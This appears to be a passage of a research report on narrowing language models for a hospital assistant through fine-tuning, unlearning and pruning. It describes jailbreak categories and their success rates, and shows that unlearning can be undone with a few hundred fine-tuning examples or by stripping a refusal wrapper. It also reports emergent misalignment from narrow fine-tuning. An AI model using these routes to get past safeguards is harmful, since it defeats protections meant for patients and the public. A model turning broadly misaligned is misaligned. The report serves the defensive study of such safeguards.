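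Fine-tuning does erase some knowledge permanently. In a simplified version of the experiment, facts that had the same possible answers as the new material eroded steadily, and subtracting the shared shift barely helped. If real models behave the same way, medical fine-tuning would slowly erase some older medical knowledge but only hide much of the unrelated knowledge, the reverse of what the hospital wants. Palit and colleagues studied only facts and only one pretrained model, so a skill such as writing exploits may behave differently.

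The evidence on skills is less direct. Tang, Wang and colleagues (*HyperRepair*, 2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion weights with low-rank adapters and found that their general abilities still suffered. They then added a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that corrects the model's final internal state on general prompts. On six tuned models, this brought the average score on general tests, including mathematics and programming, to 93.4% of the original models' level. A side network this small probably relies on abilities still present in the main model. But it was trained on labelled general examples, so it may have supplied some of the ability itself. Neither group compared its models with an oracle, so the ratio r of recovery effort to learning effort is unknown.

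### A medical model that kept its old components

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than its general counterpart on two tests. In the first, the models chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. UltraMedical scored 74.1% and the general model 76.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. In the second, they judged whether a word in a patient's record was jargon. UltraMedical scored 53.1% and the general model 58.8%, a clearer difference, although guessing would give 50%.

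In 367 of the 368 cases where UltraMedical was wrong and the general model was right, UltraMedical had labeled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon.

To find the cause, *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* splits each model's output into direct contributions from about a thousand components. These are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and the processing blocks that follow them. The same four components were the most accurate on definitions in both models, and the full rankings were similar (a weighted rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical). Switching off the top 20 components reduced both models to guessing. Using one model's top list to switch off components in the other had much the same effect.

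The researchers then adjusted the strength of each component without changing the other weights. UltraMedical's score on spotting jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half the gap, mainly because the adjustment almost eliminated the effect of two components that pushed it towards answering "jargon". The same procedure slightly lowered the general model's score. Medical fine-tuning seems to have strengthened existing components, some of them too much.

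This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already has, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models. UltraMedical's training data and procedure could have caused the difference for reasons unrelated to medicine. The method also misses indirect effects, where one component changes what a later one receives, so fine-tuning may have reorganised knowledge in ways the researchers couldn't see.

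### Looser behaviour outside the task

For an instruction-tuned model, refusing harmful requests is also an out-of-domain ability, and the task loss does not protect it. As a baseline for their own method, Sasaki and colleagues fine-tuned four such models on harmless medical instructions alone, then asked them 100 harmful questions. They also combined each question with 20 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. Another model judged whether the answers were harmful.

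| Model | Plain questions, before | Plain questions, after | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7% | 16% | 52.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 9% | 18.1% | 60.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1% | 11% | 14.2% | 39.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0% | 6% | 29.2% | 45.9% |

All four models gave more harmful answers to plain questions. Three of them also became much easier to jailbreak. The exception, Llama-3.2-1B, gave harmful answers to half the jailbreak prompts before fine-tuning, so its rate had less room to rise.

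Fine-tuning on mathematics had less consistent effects. It raised Llama-3.2-1B's harmful answers to the plain questions from 7% to 61%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 2% to 0%. A firm therefore can't predict the effect from how harmless its data look. The most likely explanation is that the training examples always reward answering and never show a refusal. The models could already give the harmful answers before the medical training, which only made those answers easier to bring out.

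When the training data are harmful, the damage can spread further. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to complete programs with insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this could make the model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as those about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Later experiments produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by fine-tuning them on narrow sets of risky financial advice, extreme-sports recommendations or bad medical advice. A single adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank, was enough to produce the effect.

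Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious when the test prompt was closer to the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. They dispute two popular explanations, that the model takes on something like a villain's persona and that training pushes it along a general direction for misalignment. They found that the effect differed from a change of persona and that no misalignment direction carried over from one tuned model to another.

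*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training and test prompts in overlapping ways. Both results suggest that misalignment spreads between similar prompts, much as useful learning does.

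This gives the hospital some help choosing tests, but it is also bad news because any bad advice that gets into the training set will be closest to medical prompts, which staff write all day.

### Which bound fine-tuning supports

Fine-tuning alone can support at most the ordinary-use bound, and the evidence for that comes only from sampling the finished model. The hospital's contract allows a working exploit in fewer than one of 300 plain requests. The medically tuned models above gave harmful answers to between 6% and 16% of plain harmful questions, and even 6% is 18 in 300. The hospital's own rate could be much lower, because not all of those questions were about exploits and a small model's harmful answer may not contain working code. The hospital would have to test its model to find out, and repeat the test after every update.

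The any-prompt bound fails more clearly. Twenty ready-made jailbreaks got harmful answers from the tuned models 39% to 60% of the time, and nobody had searched for better ones. The retraining-cost bound is even stricter, and the firm would have no grounds for promising it, because the training never penalised the assistant for being able to write exploits.

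## Unlearning everything outside the task

Fine-tuning changes a model's unwanted abilities only as a side effect, because its loss doesn't measure them. Unlearning adds a loss term that falls as the model gets worse at them. The hospital's firm would gather a forget set, representing what the assistant should lose, and a retain set, representing what it should keep, and train on both at once.

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace unlearning to privacy rules, which created a need to delete particular training examples from finished models. The goal was a model indistinguishable from an oracle model, which is one retrained without those examples. Removing a capability is a vaguer task. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, point out that developers often don't know which training texts gave a model a particular capability. Developers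 can still make outputs like those in the forget set less likely, while changing the model's other outputs as little as possible.

### Three unlearning losses

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common losses. Gradient difference runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + L_retain(θ)

Both terms are the usual prediction loss. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total by making the model worse at predicting the forget set. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit. When the probability of a token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, for example, its loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2. Training can therefore keep distorting the weights long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text. Lizzo and Heck describe gradient ascent, which is this method without the retain term, as notoriously unstable in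 large models and likely to damage unrelated abilities.

Entropy maximisation gives training a place to stop:

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

L_uniform is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on the forget set and a uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability (0.00001 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens). The term reaches zero when the two distributions match, which makes the model's predictions on the forget set equivalent to random guesses.

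Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its outputs:

L(θ) = E_forget ‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain ‖h_θ(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h_θ(x) is the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) is the original model's activation at the same layer. The direction u is random, c sets how far to push along it, and α sets the weight of the retain term. The later layers receive something close to noise when the model reads forget-set text, but nearly the same activations as before when it reads retain-set text.

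Lee and colleagues tried the losses on a small model that could do arithmetic, aiming to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. After entropy maximisation, the model solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. After RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%.

### A test of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the test that most of this research uses. The test, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Its questions are proxies because a public list of questions about how to build a weapon would itself help people build one. They cover knowledge that leads to the dangerous material, lies close to it, or forms a part of it. The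 cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it, and include some very simple exploit writing.

Li and colleagues took their biology forget set from the research papers behind the questions and their cybersecurity forget set from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An earlier version of their method, called CUT, compared the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some topic with those on "You are an expert at" it, and pushed the activations towards the novice ones rather than in a random direction. They did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

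RMU lowered WMDP scores considerably while mostly preserving scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. Researchers still use both benchmarks to evaluate newer methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that, in two models, beats RMU at unlearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity content and keeps MMLU scores slightly higher.

McKinney and colleagues also tested their method on WMDP. It replaces many small training steps with a few large ones:

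θ ← θ + η G⁻¹ ∇F(θ)

F rises as the forget-set outputs become less likely. G is a matrix that estimates how much any small change to the weights would alter the model's outputs on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of the step that would disturb the retained outputs and enlarges the rest. For a large model, the matrix would be too big to use in full, so the researchers approximate it. They report strong suppression with less change to the retained outputs than earlier methods, but offer no formal guarantee.

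Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. That inference is reasonable for an ordinary model but much weaker after unlearning, which trains the model to respond badly to exactly this material. Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge and could not recover it with adversarial prompts or with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Lee and colleagues, however, recovered it with brief fine-tuning.

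### Why a forget list suits narrowing badly

All these methods require a list of what to remove. A developer who wants a general model without knowledge of bioweapons can at least start that list, but the hospital would have to list everything except medicine, including skills nobody has thought to test for.

Even one topic is hard to list well. Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen forget set removes too little or too much. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts as a retain set, but got better results with general Wikipedia articles, because training on text similar to the forget set partly restored the knowledge they were trying to remove. The hospital can't use the same solution, because its retain set has to be medical, and medicine overlaps with the virology it might want to remove.

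A list of content to unlearn also has to cover the ways people might ask for it. Sasaki and colleagues trained the same four models on medical instructions while making them unlearn 40,000 harmful questions and answers. None of the models then gave a harmful answer to any of 100 plain harmful questions from a separate set. When the researchers combined those questions with 20 jailbreaks, between 21% and 42% of the attempts succeeded. Three of the four models were easier to jailbreak than the originals, probably because the medical training had weakened their safeguards, as it did when used alone.

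In the models' activations, plain harmful questions formed a cluster where unlearning had disabled the model. Jailbreaks probably worked because they moved the same questions out of this cluster and towards ordinary requests, which the model still handled normally.

Lists sometimes work. When the researchers kept mathematics instead of medicine, the same procedure cut jailbreak success to below 1% in two models, but left it at 11% and 42% in the others. Eraser, a technique that adds random text around the harmful questions during unlearning, cut the rate to below 1% in Llama-3.2-3B but left it at 45% in OLMo-2-7B with medical training. A firm that relied on a list would have to check afterwards whether it had worked on its model.

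### Listing only what to keep

Exclusive Unlearning, the method Sasaki and colleagues propose, has no forget list. The developer supplies only the retained data, and the model itself writes the text to be forgotten. The forgetting term is

L_forget(θ) = E[log p_θ(x)], with x written by the model

Training lowers this by making the model's own writing less probable. A short calculation shows where that leads. Suppose each text has T tokens and the vocabulary has V. A uniform distribution gives every possible text a probability of 1/Vᵀ, so

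KL(p_θ ‖ uniform) = E[log p_θ(x)] + T log V

Since T log V is fixed, lowering the forgetting term is the same as bringing the model closer to uniform guessing. The target is the one entropy maximisation uses, but it now applies to whatever the model tends to write. The full loss adds ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data:

L(θ) = λ L_forget(θ) + (1 − λ) L_retain(θ)

A larger λ puts more weight on forgetting. The forgetting term penalizes everything the model has learned, including grammar, while the retaining term preserves whatever the model needs for the medical examples.

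The researchers gave each model the formatting that comes before a user's message and let it write a 64-token message, then a 128-token reply. They collected 40,000 such pairs, using settings that made the writing unusually varied. The generated text worked better than text from Wikipedia or from the Pile, a large mixed collection.

The method still has some of the problem of lists, because it uses 40,000 samples to represent everything the model can do. When the researchers shortened the invented messages from 64 tokens to 16, jailbreak success on Llama-3.2-1B rose from almost zero to 33–40%. They conclude that covering a wide range of inputs is especially important. A skill that a model seldom shows unprompted, such as writing a working exploit, might hardly appear in the samples. The model could still lose that skill if the forgetting spreads from similar text, but the researchers did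 not test this for exploits.

### Results with medicine retained

Sasaki and colleagues preserved the model's medical ability by training it on 40,000 medical instructions. The medical score below is the average across four multiple-choice tests. The jailbreak columns show the share of 2,000 jailbreak attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Model | Medical score, before | Medical score, after | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after |
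|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.7% | 36.1% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.9% | 44.7% | 18.1% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 33.9% | 35.4% | 14.2% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50.6% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 0.3% |

(The paper elsewhere gives Llama-3.2-3B a starting score of 47.7%, which would turn the gain into a loss.) A second set of 4,340 jailbreak attempts gave similar results, with no model above 0.3%.

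The safety figures are striking, but the medical ones are less informative. Guessing would score a little over 25% on these tests, so the two smallest models had little medical knowledge to lose. The largest model had the most, and its score fell three points. Ordinary medical fine-tuning alone lowered its score by nearly as much.

The researchers also had GPT-5 score free-text answers on five-point scales. Exclusive Unlearning and ordinary fine-tuning scored almost the same overall. For OLMo-2-7B, however, Exclusive Unlearning lowered the average usefulness score on one set of medical instructions from 3.70 to 3.31, although accuracy rose slightly. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered usefulness, but only to 3.53. A hospital would want to know what those answers had lost before using the assistant to draft letters.

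The setting of λ mattered more for some models than for others. The best setting the researchers found was 0.6 for three of the models and 0.95 for the fourth, OLMo-2-1B. At 0.6, OLMo-2-1B still gave harmful answers to 7% of one set of plain questions and 10% of another.

### An uneven boundary

If the method worked perfectly, a model would fail at everything outside medicine. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of the model's original margin over random guessing that remained.

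| Test | Before | After | Guessing | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 70.5% | 57.4% | 25% | 71% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 39.4% | 34.3% | 25% | 65% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 75.8% | 60.7% | 50% | 41% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 39.3% | 29.8% | 25% | 33% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 50.7% | 29.5% | 25% | 17% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 18.5% | 0.0% | 0% | 0% |

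Sasaki and colleagues explain the pattern by how similar the requests are to medical ones. They plotted the models' activations and found that some general questions lay close to the medical ones, while harmful questions lay far away. Many of the general requests the model still handled concerned health, sleep, food or biology.

Similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the model also still handled requests to apologize to a customer about a late order, play a survivor in a post-apocalyptic world, and answer a question about nuclear fusion. Some of the difference between tests may come from scoring. On GSM8K the model has to write out a correct answer, so a model that produces nonsense gets zero. On a multiple-choice test, standard scoring software compares the probabilities the model gives to the printed options. A model whose probabilities are close to uniform can still rank the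 right option slightly higher. If that happened here, the zero on GSM8K overstates how much arithmetic the model lost, and the science scores reflect knowledge that it could no longer express in writing.

For the hospital, the most worrying subjects are the dangerous ones closest to medicine. Exploit code has little in common with a discharge letter, so the model may well forget it. But a question about making a virus spread more easily uses the same vocabulary as a question about treating it, so the retaining term could protect the model's ability to answer both. Sasaki and colleagues did not run WMDP on these models. A firm might use Exclusive Unlearning for distant subjects and a forget list for dangerous ones that border on medicine, but Sasaki and colleagues did not test that combination either.

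### The refusal wrapper

When one of these models receives a harmful question, a separate program shows the user the fixed sentence "I can't answer the instruction." The program first lets the model generate 256 tokens, picks 32 positions at random, and measures how close the model's token probabilities there were to uniform. If they were close enough, it discards the text and returns the refusal.

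The jailbreak figures therefore describe a model with a wrapper around it. The wrapper probably accounts for only a small part of them, because the text it discarded was almost always a useless jumble of unrelated words, and changing the threshold made almost no difference. But its exact contribution is unknown, because the paper reports no success rates without it. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the wrapper. The comparison between Exclusive Unlearning, the forget-list method and Eraser is fair, because all three were tested with the same wrapper.

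With the wrapper in place, the results are good but insufficient evidence that the models meet the hospital's bound for ordinary use. Three of the four models gave no harmful answers to 317 plain harmful questions, and the fourth gave one. By the rule of three used earlier, no harmful answers in 317 puts the true rate below about 1%, but the contract requires a rate below one in 300.

There is still no bound that holds for any prompt. The 20 jailbreaks, which include role-play, fake developer modes and questions cut into pieces, were not designed to defeat this method. None of the six categories focuses on disguising a harmful request as a clinical one, the obvious attack on a medical model. If the boundary does depend on similarity to medicine, this disguise would move the request closer to what the model can still do.

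### Reversal with 400 ordinary examples

Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned one of their unlearned models on 400 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions with answers. The attack success rate rose to about 40%. They don't name the model or the set of attacks, so it is unclear exactly how much of the original behaviour came back. Between 14% and 53% of the first set of jailbreaks had worked on the four original models, so 40% is at least in the same range.

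The content of the 400 examples matters more than their number. If a model produces exploits after being fine-tuned on exploits, the fine-tuning may have taught it to write them. But these examples were everyday instructions, which teach very little about causing harm, so the model must already have had most of that knowledge in its weights. Sasaki and colleagues also conclude that their method suppresses harmful capabilities without fully erasing them. The ratio r is unknown because there was no oracle model for comparison, but it seems very unlikely to be near 1.

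This result rules out the retraining-cost bound, because 400 harmless examples were enough to undo much of the protection, and the hospital's contract allows an attacker 5,000 examples of exploit code. The method is also incompatible with the hospital's regular updates, since the researchers recommend it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards. Purely medical updates might do less damage than training on general instructions, but the researchers did not test that.

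McKinney and colleagues offer a partial remedy for accidental reversal. Fine-tuning weakened their unlearning too, but they could often restore it by adding the same change to the weights again, without recalculating it. The hospital could do this after each update. This would not stop an intruder who had copied the weights, because the intruder could skip that step. Lee and colleagues got more lasting results by distilling an unlearned model into a new network, which takes far more computing.

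### Whether unlearning reaches the right weights

The quick reversal suggests that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge largely intact. This is hard to check directly because researchers don't normally know which weights hold a given fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing in advance which weights would hold the facts.

The experiment used 1,200 people picked at random from PANORAMA, an existing collection of made-up personal profiles that include email addresses, phone numbers, driver's licences and birth cities. The people were divided into six groups, each with its own randomly chosen 5% of the weights set aside for the groups. Two open-weight models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, were then pretrained further. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any of the models' weights. The models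 memorised enough to be useful with 5% of the weights per group, but not with 1% or 2%. At 5%, their general abilities hardly changed.

The researchers then tried to make the models forget three of the groups and keep the other three. They compared three existing methods:

- SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, but pushes less as the model forgets them, which avoids the endless pushing of gradient difference.
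- AlphaEdit changes certain early and middle layers, and restricts the changes so that other facts stay the same.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find parts of the network where the unwanted and wanted facts differ, and changes only those.

They also built OracleGrad, which applies plain gradient difference but is allowed to change only the weights that hold the unwanted facts. No real developer could use it, because it requires knowing where those weights are.

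To measure precision, they scored every weight by how strongly unlearning had changed it, trying several ways of scoring and keeping the one most favourable to each method. The localisation score is the chance that a random weight from the right set ranks above a random weight from outside it. A perfect method would get 1, and one that ignored location would get 0.5. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

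| Method | Tokens of forgotten addresses still correct | Localisation score |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 |

The localisation scores were nearly identical for the other kinds of fact and for the larger model. SimNPO often looked excellent when judged by outputs alone. It reduced the share of correct tokens in driver's licence numbers to below 1% in both models, but its localisation score stayed close to chance.

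A score near 0.5 means that a method changed the right weights no more than it changed the others, not that it left them alone. Such indiscriminate change can damage the model. In the 7-billion-weight model, SimNPO lowered the MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5.

Boglioni and colleagues next tried to recover the forgotten facts by fine-tuning the unlearned models on a separate set of invented people, then asking up to 200 times for each forgotten detail. They recovered many email addresses from the models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with OracleGrad. The researchers take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases knowledge, while imprecise unlearning only hides it. The evidence for that link is mixed, because phone and licence numbers were as hard to recover after SimNPO as after OracleGrad, despite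 SimNPO's poor localisation.

The experiment was also easier than the task a hospital would face. The researchers planted each group of facts in a small, separate set of weights, and they acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary models may not be so concentrated. They had the models forget one type of detail, such as email addresses, and keep another, such as licence numbers, because some methods did badly when both sets were of the same type. They studied facts about people, not skills, and did not test RMU or Exclusive Unlearning. If programming and medical reasoning use the same weights, as the shared-reasoning hypothesis implies, even a developer who knew exactly which weights those were could not delete one without harming the other. For sensitive data, Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining what the model memorises to known weights during training, so that nobody has to search for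 it later.

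## Pruning parts of the network

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network, such as single weights, neurons or whole layers. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function and sends the output on through a second set of weights. To delete a neuron, a developer deletes both sets of weights. The hospital would get a smaller assistant that costs less to run. The assistant might also be safer, since nobody can reactivate weights that are no longer in the file, but only if the deleted weights held the unwanted skills.

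### Scoring, deleting and retraining

Michaud and colleagues give each neuron an ablation score, which measures how much the loss on the retained domain changes when they delete that neuron and leave the others alone:

s(g) = |L(θ) − L(θ without g)|

Here g is the neuron's group of weights, and L is the average loss on examples from the retained domain. The researchers delete the neurons with the lowest scores until the network is as small as they want. They then train the remaining network briefly on the retained domain to repair the damage.

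Suppose a tiny medical model has four neurons and a loss of 2.00 on medical text (the figures are invented):

| Neuron deleted | Loss without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

To halve the network, the firm would delete neurons 2 and 4. The loss might then rise well above 2.01. If the two neurons do the same job, deleting either one alone has little effect, so both get low scores even though the network needs one of them. The scores also measure only how much each neuron matters for medicine, so pruning will remove a neuron that is essential for writing exploits only if the network doesn't need it for medicine.

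A large model can have over 100,000 neurons, and deleting each one in turn to measure the loss takes too long. The researchers therefore estimate the score from the gradient, which they need to calculate only once for the whole network:

ŝ(g) = |Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ) × (−θᵢ)|, summed over the weights i in g

Each term multiplies the slope of the loss by the change needed to bring the weight to zero. If neuron 1 had only two weights, 0.5 and −0.2, with slopes of −0.4 and 0.1, the estimate would be (−0.4 × −0.5) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.22. This differs from the true score of 0.30 because the slope changes as the weights move.

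Michaud and colleagues checked the estimate on Llama-3.2-1B using a batch of Python code. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Removing one of those dimensions affects every layer, which is probably too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate.

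A developer can also prepare a network for pruning by training it further on the retained domain with a penalty called group lasso. The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) + λ Σ √(Σ θᵢ²)

where the inner sum runs over the weights of one neuron, the outer sum runs over all neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take two neurons with two weights each. If the first has weights 3 and 4 and the second has 0 and 0, the penalty is 5 + 0 = 5. If the first has 3 and 0 and the second has 0 and 4, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7, although the network contains the same four numbers. Training therefore tends to gather the large weights into a few neurons. The penalty also pulls just as hard on a neuron with small weights as on one with large weights, so a neuron that contributes nothing to the retained domain shrinks all the way to zero.

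### Why skills share neurons

Pruning is hard because each skill draws on many neurons, and a single neuron often responds to many unrelated inputs. Researchers call this a distributed representation. It arises partly because ordinary training rewards a network only for good predictions, not for keeping its skills separate.

Another possible reason is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a pattern across several neurons. For example, a layer with only two neurons could signal three subjects like this:

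| Subject | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Programming | −0.5 | −0.87 |

This works well as long as few texts are about two of the subjects at once. A firm that wanted to keep medicine would delete neuron 2, which medicine doesn't use. Law and programming would both still produce −0.5 on neuron 1, so the network could no longer tell them apart, but some of the signal would remain for later training to build on.

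### Unlearning by pruning in parity networks

Michaud and colleagues tested how much this matters on a version of the parity task described earlier. They trained small networks on six simple subtasks, A to F, and on two composite tasks, ABC and DEF. They then tried to keep ABC and remove DEF. In the trained networks, some neurons had high ablation scores for tasks in both groups.

Deleting the neurons that mattered least for ABC quickly made the networks worse at ABC, but another 1,000 training steps often restored their performance. That is too little training to learn ABC from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived the pruning. The researchers applied the same reasoning to DEF, the unwanted task. They pruned each network as far as they could while still being able to retrain it to 98% accuracy on ABC, and found that brief retraining could often partly restore DEF. The results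 varied greatly with the random initial weights, and in some networks the same procedure eliminated DEF permanently. A developer would not know in advance whether pruning a particular network this way would eliminate DEF.

Group lasso worked much better. After 10,000 steps of training on ABC with the penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing ABC, and they could not recover DEF at any level of pruning.

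This is some of the best evidence that narrowing can remove a skill, because it includes a relearning test and a rough comparison with learning from scratch. DEF did not come back during the short relearning test, but relearning it might still take less time than a new network would need to learn it, so the ratio r remains unknown. The two skills were also unusually easy to separate. ABC and DEF use different input bits, so a network can perform ABC without anything it learned about DEF. Medicine and programming, by contrast, both need language and arithmetic, so a penalty that preserves whatever medicine needs would also preserve part of what programming needs.

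### Pruning compared with distillation

The researchers next compared pruning with two other ways to make a small, specialized network. They could train a new network from scratch on the narrow task, or use distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

The first comparison used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the even digits as the retained domain. The general network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each and recognised 98.7% of digits correctly. Every small network had to reach 97% accuracy. For a given number of neurons, pruning with either group lasso or estimated scores needed fewer training examples than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning could also produce smaller networks, while the other methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. However, group lasso was very sensitive to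 its settings.

The second comparison used Llama-3.2-1B, with Python files as the retained domain. Deleting even a small share of the neurons raised the loss sharply, but a little more training on Python brought it back down. Group lasso made the model easier to prune but slightly worsened its performance. Overall it was less efficient than pruning and retraining alone, so the researchers used the simpler method for the comparison. Pruning and retraining took much less data than training a new model from scratch and, for a given size and loss, much less than distillation from Llama-3.1-8B.

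The pruned model has this advantage partly because it kept weights from Meta's pretraining, while the other models started with random weights. Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which distillation worked considerably better when the student was pretrained first. They also say that their language models were probably not trained with the best settings. The comparison is still the relevant one for a hospital that can download a pretrained model for free.

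The most surprising result was that deleting neurons at random did more damage at first than deleting those with the lowest scores, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, the researchers removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions. When the model pruned by score had recovered the original model's loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. Scoring the neurons had not identified a set of Python neurons worth protecting. If the choice of neurons hardly matters, any narrowing must come mostly from retraining, which repairs the network for Python alone.

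Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the digit and Python models outside their domains, so nobody knows how much pruning narrowed them. The pruned Python model, for example, may have lost its knowledge of medicine or kept most of it. These two experiments show that pruning is an efficient way to make a small specialist, but they provide no evidence that the specialist is limited to its domain.

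### How specialised the neurons are

Other researchers have found more specialisation. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, started from Qwen models already tuned for mathematics or programming. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the target task than on two distractor tasks, answering questions about a passage and everyday dialogue:

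S = (average activity on target − average activity on distractors) ÷ standard deviation

Before any retraining, deleting the lowest-scoring neurons always preserved more of the target skill than deleting neurons at random. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% instead made the models fail completely at the target task, while their question answering and dialogue stayed fairly stable. These results are compatible with the Python result, because Michaud and colleagues also found that scoring helped until retraining made up the difference.

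The experiment is also one of the few to measure a pruned model outside its domain. Deleting the neurons that favoured the distractors changed the models' answers on those tasks more than random deletion did. But Siam and colleagues measured only how similar the answers were to the original model's, so a different answer that was still correct would count as a loss. They also left programming out of the distractors for the mathematics models, because earlier work suggests that the two skills share underlying structure. A hospital that wants to separate medicine from virology has the same difficulty.

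The specialisation was too weak for neurons to be removed with little loss of performance. The larger mathematics model's score fell from 94% to 86% after the researchers deleted 20% of the neurons in its feed-forward layers, and to 58% after they deleted 35%. Retraining after the 35% cut raised the score to only 74%. Siam and colleagues note that their method of ranking neurons can place one that is useful for both kinds of task as low as one that is useful for neither, which may have contributed to the losses.

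### Specialists that keep general skills

Most work on pruning for a domain tries to preserve general ability. D-Pruner, a method from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, does so explicitly. It first uses general text to estimate how important each weight is to the model as a whole. It then scores the weights on medical or legal text with this loss:

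L = L_domain + λ Σ Gₘ (W′ₘ − Wₘ)²

Gₘ is the general importance of weight m, Wₘ is its original value and W′ₘ is the value it would have after a training step. The second term penalizes changes to generally important weights, which raises their scores and helps protect them from deletion.

The researchers deleted half the weights they considered in LLaMA2-7B, and its perplexity on a medical textbook rose only from 5.49 to 6.96. When they left out the term for general importance, it rose to 7.23, so protecting general weights also helped slightly on the medical text. Deleting 60% of these weights raised perplexity to 15, and 70% raised it to 224.

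Zhang and colleagues also compared which weights the method kept for different domains. It kept half the weights for each domain, and in some parts of the network only 35% of all weights were kept for both. They describe the selections as quite different, but even in those parts, about 70% of the weights kept for one domain were also kept for the other, compared with about 50% if the selections had been random. This overlap is what one would expect if specialised knowledge depends on general skills.

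Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, delete only neurons that matter little to a chosen language, domain and task. When they cut Llama3-8B by 25% without retraining it, the resulting experts kept 83% to 92% of the original model's average score in their specialities and 80% of its average score on general tests. The researchers count keeping this general ability as a success, but a hospital that wanted a bounded assistant would not, because the expert is hardly narrower than the original model.

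Many pruning methods use sample texts, called calibration data, to decide which weights to delete. Taking these texts from a single domain can strongly affect which skills the model keeps. In one test, *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) reports deleting 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with only school mathematics problems as calibration data. The pruned model scored 84.5 on other mathematics tests and 7.0 on programming. The size of the effect depends on the pruning method: the choice of calibration data changed the overall score by up to 18.8 points with one method but only 4.4 with another. *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) mixes ordinary text, code and mathematics to prevent the loss of other skills. A firm that wanted a narrow medical model could instead calibrate on medical text alone.

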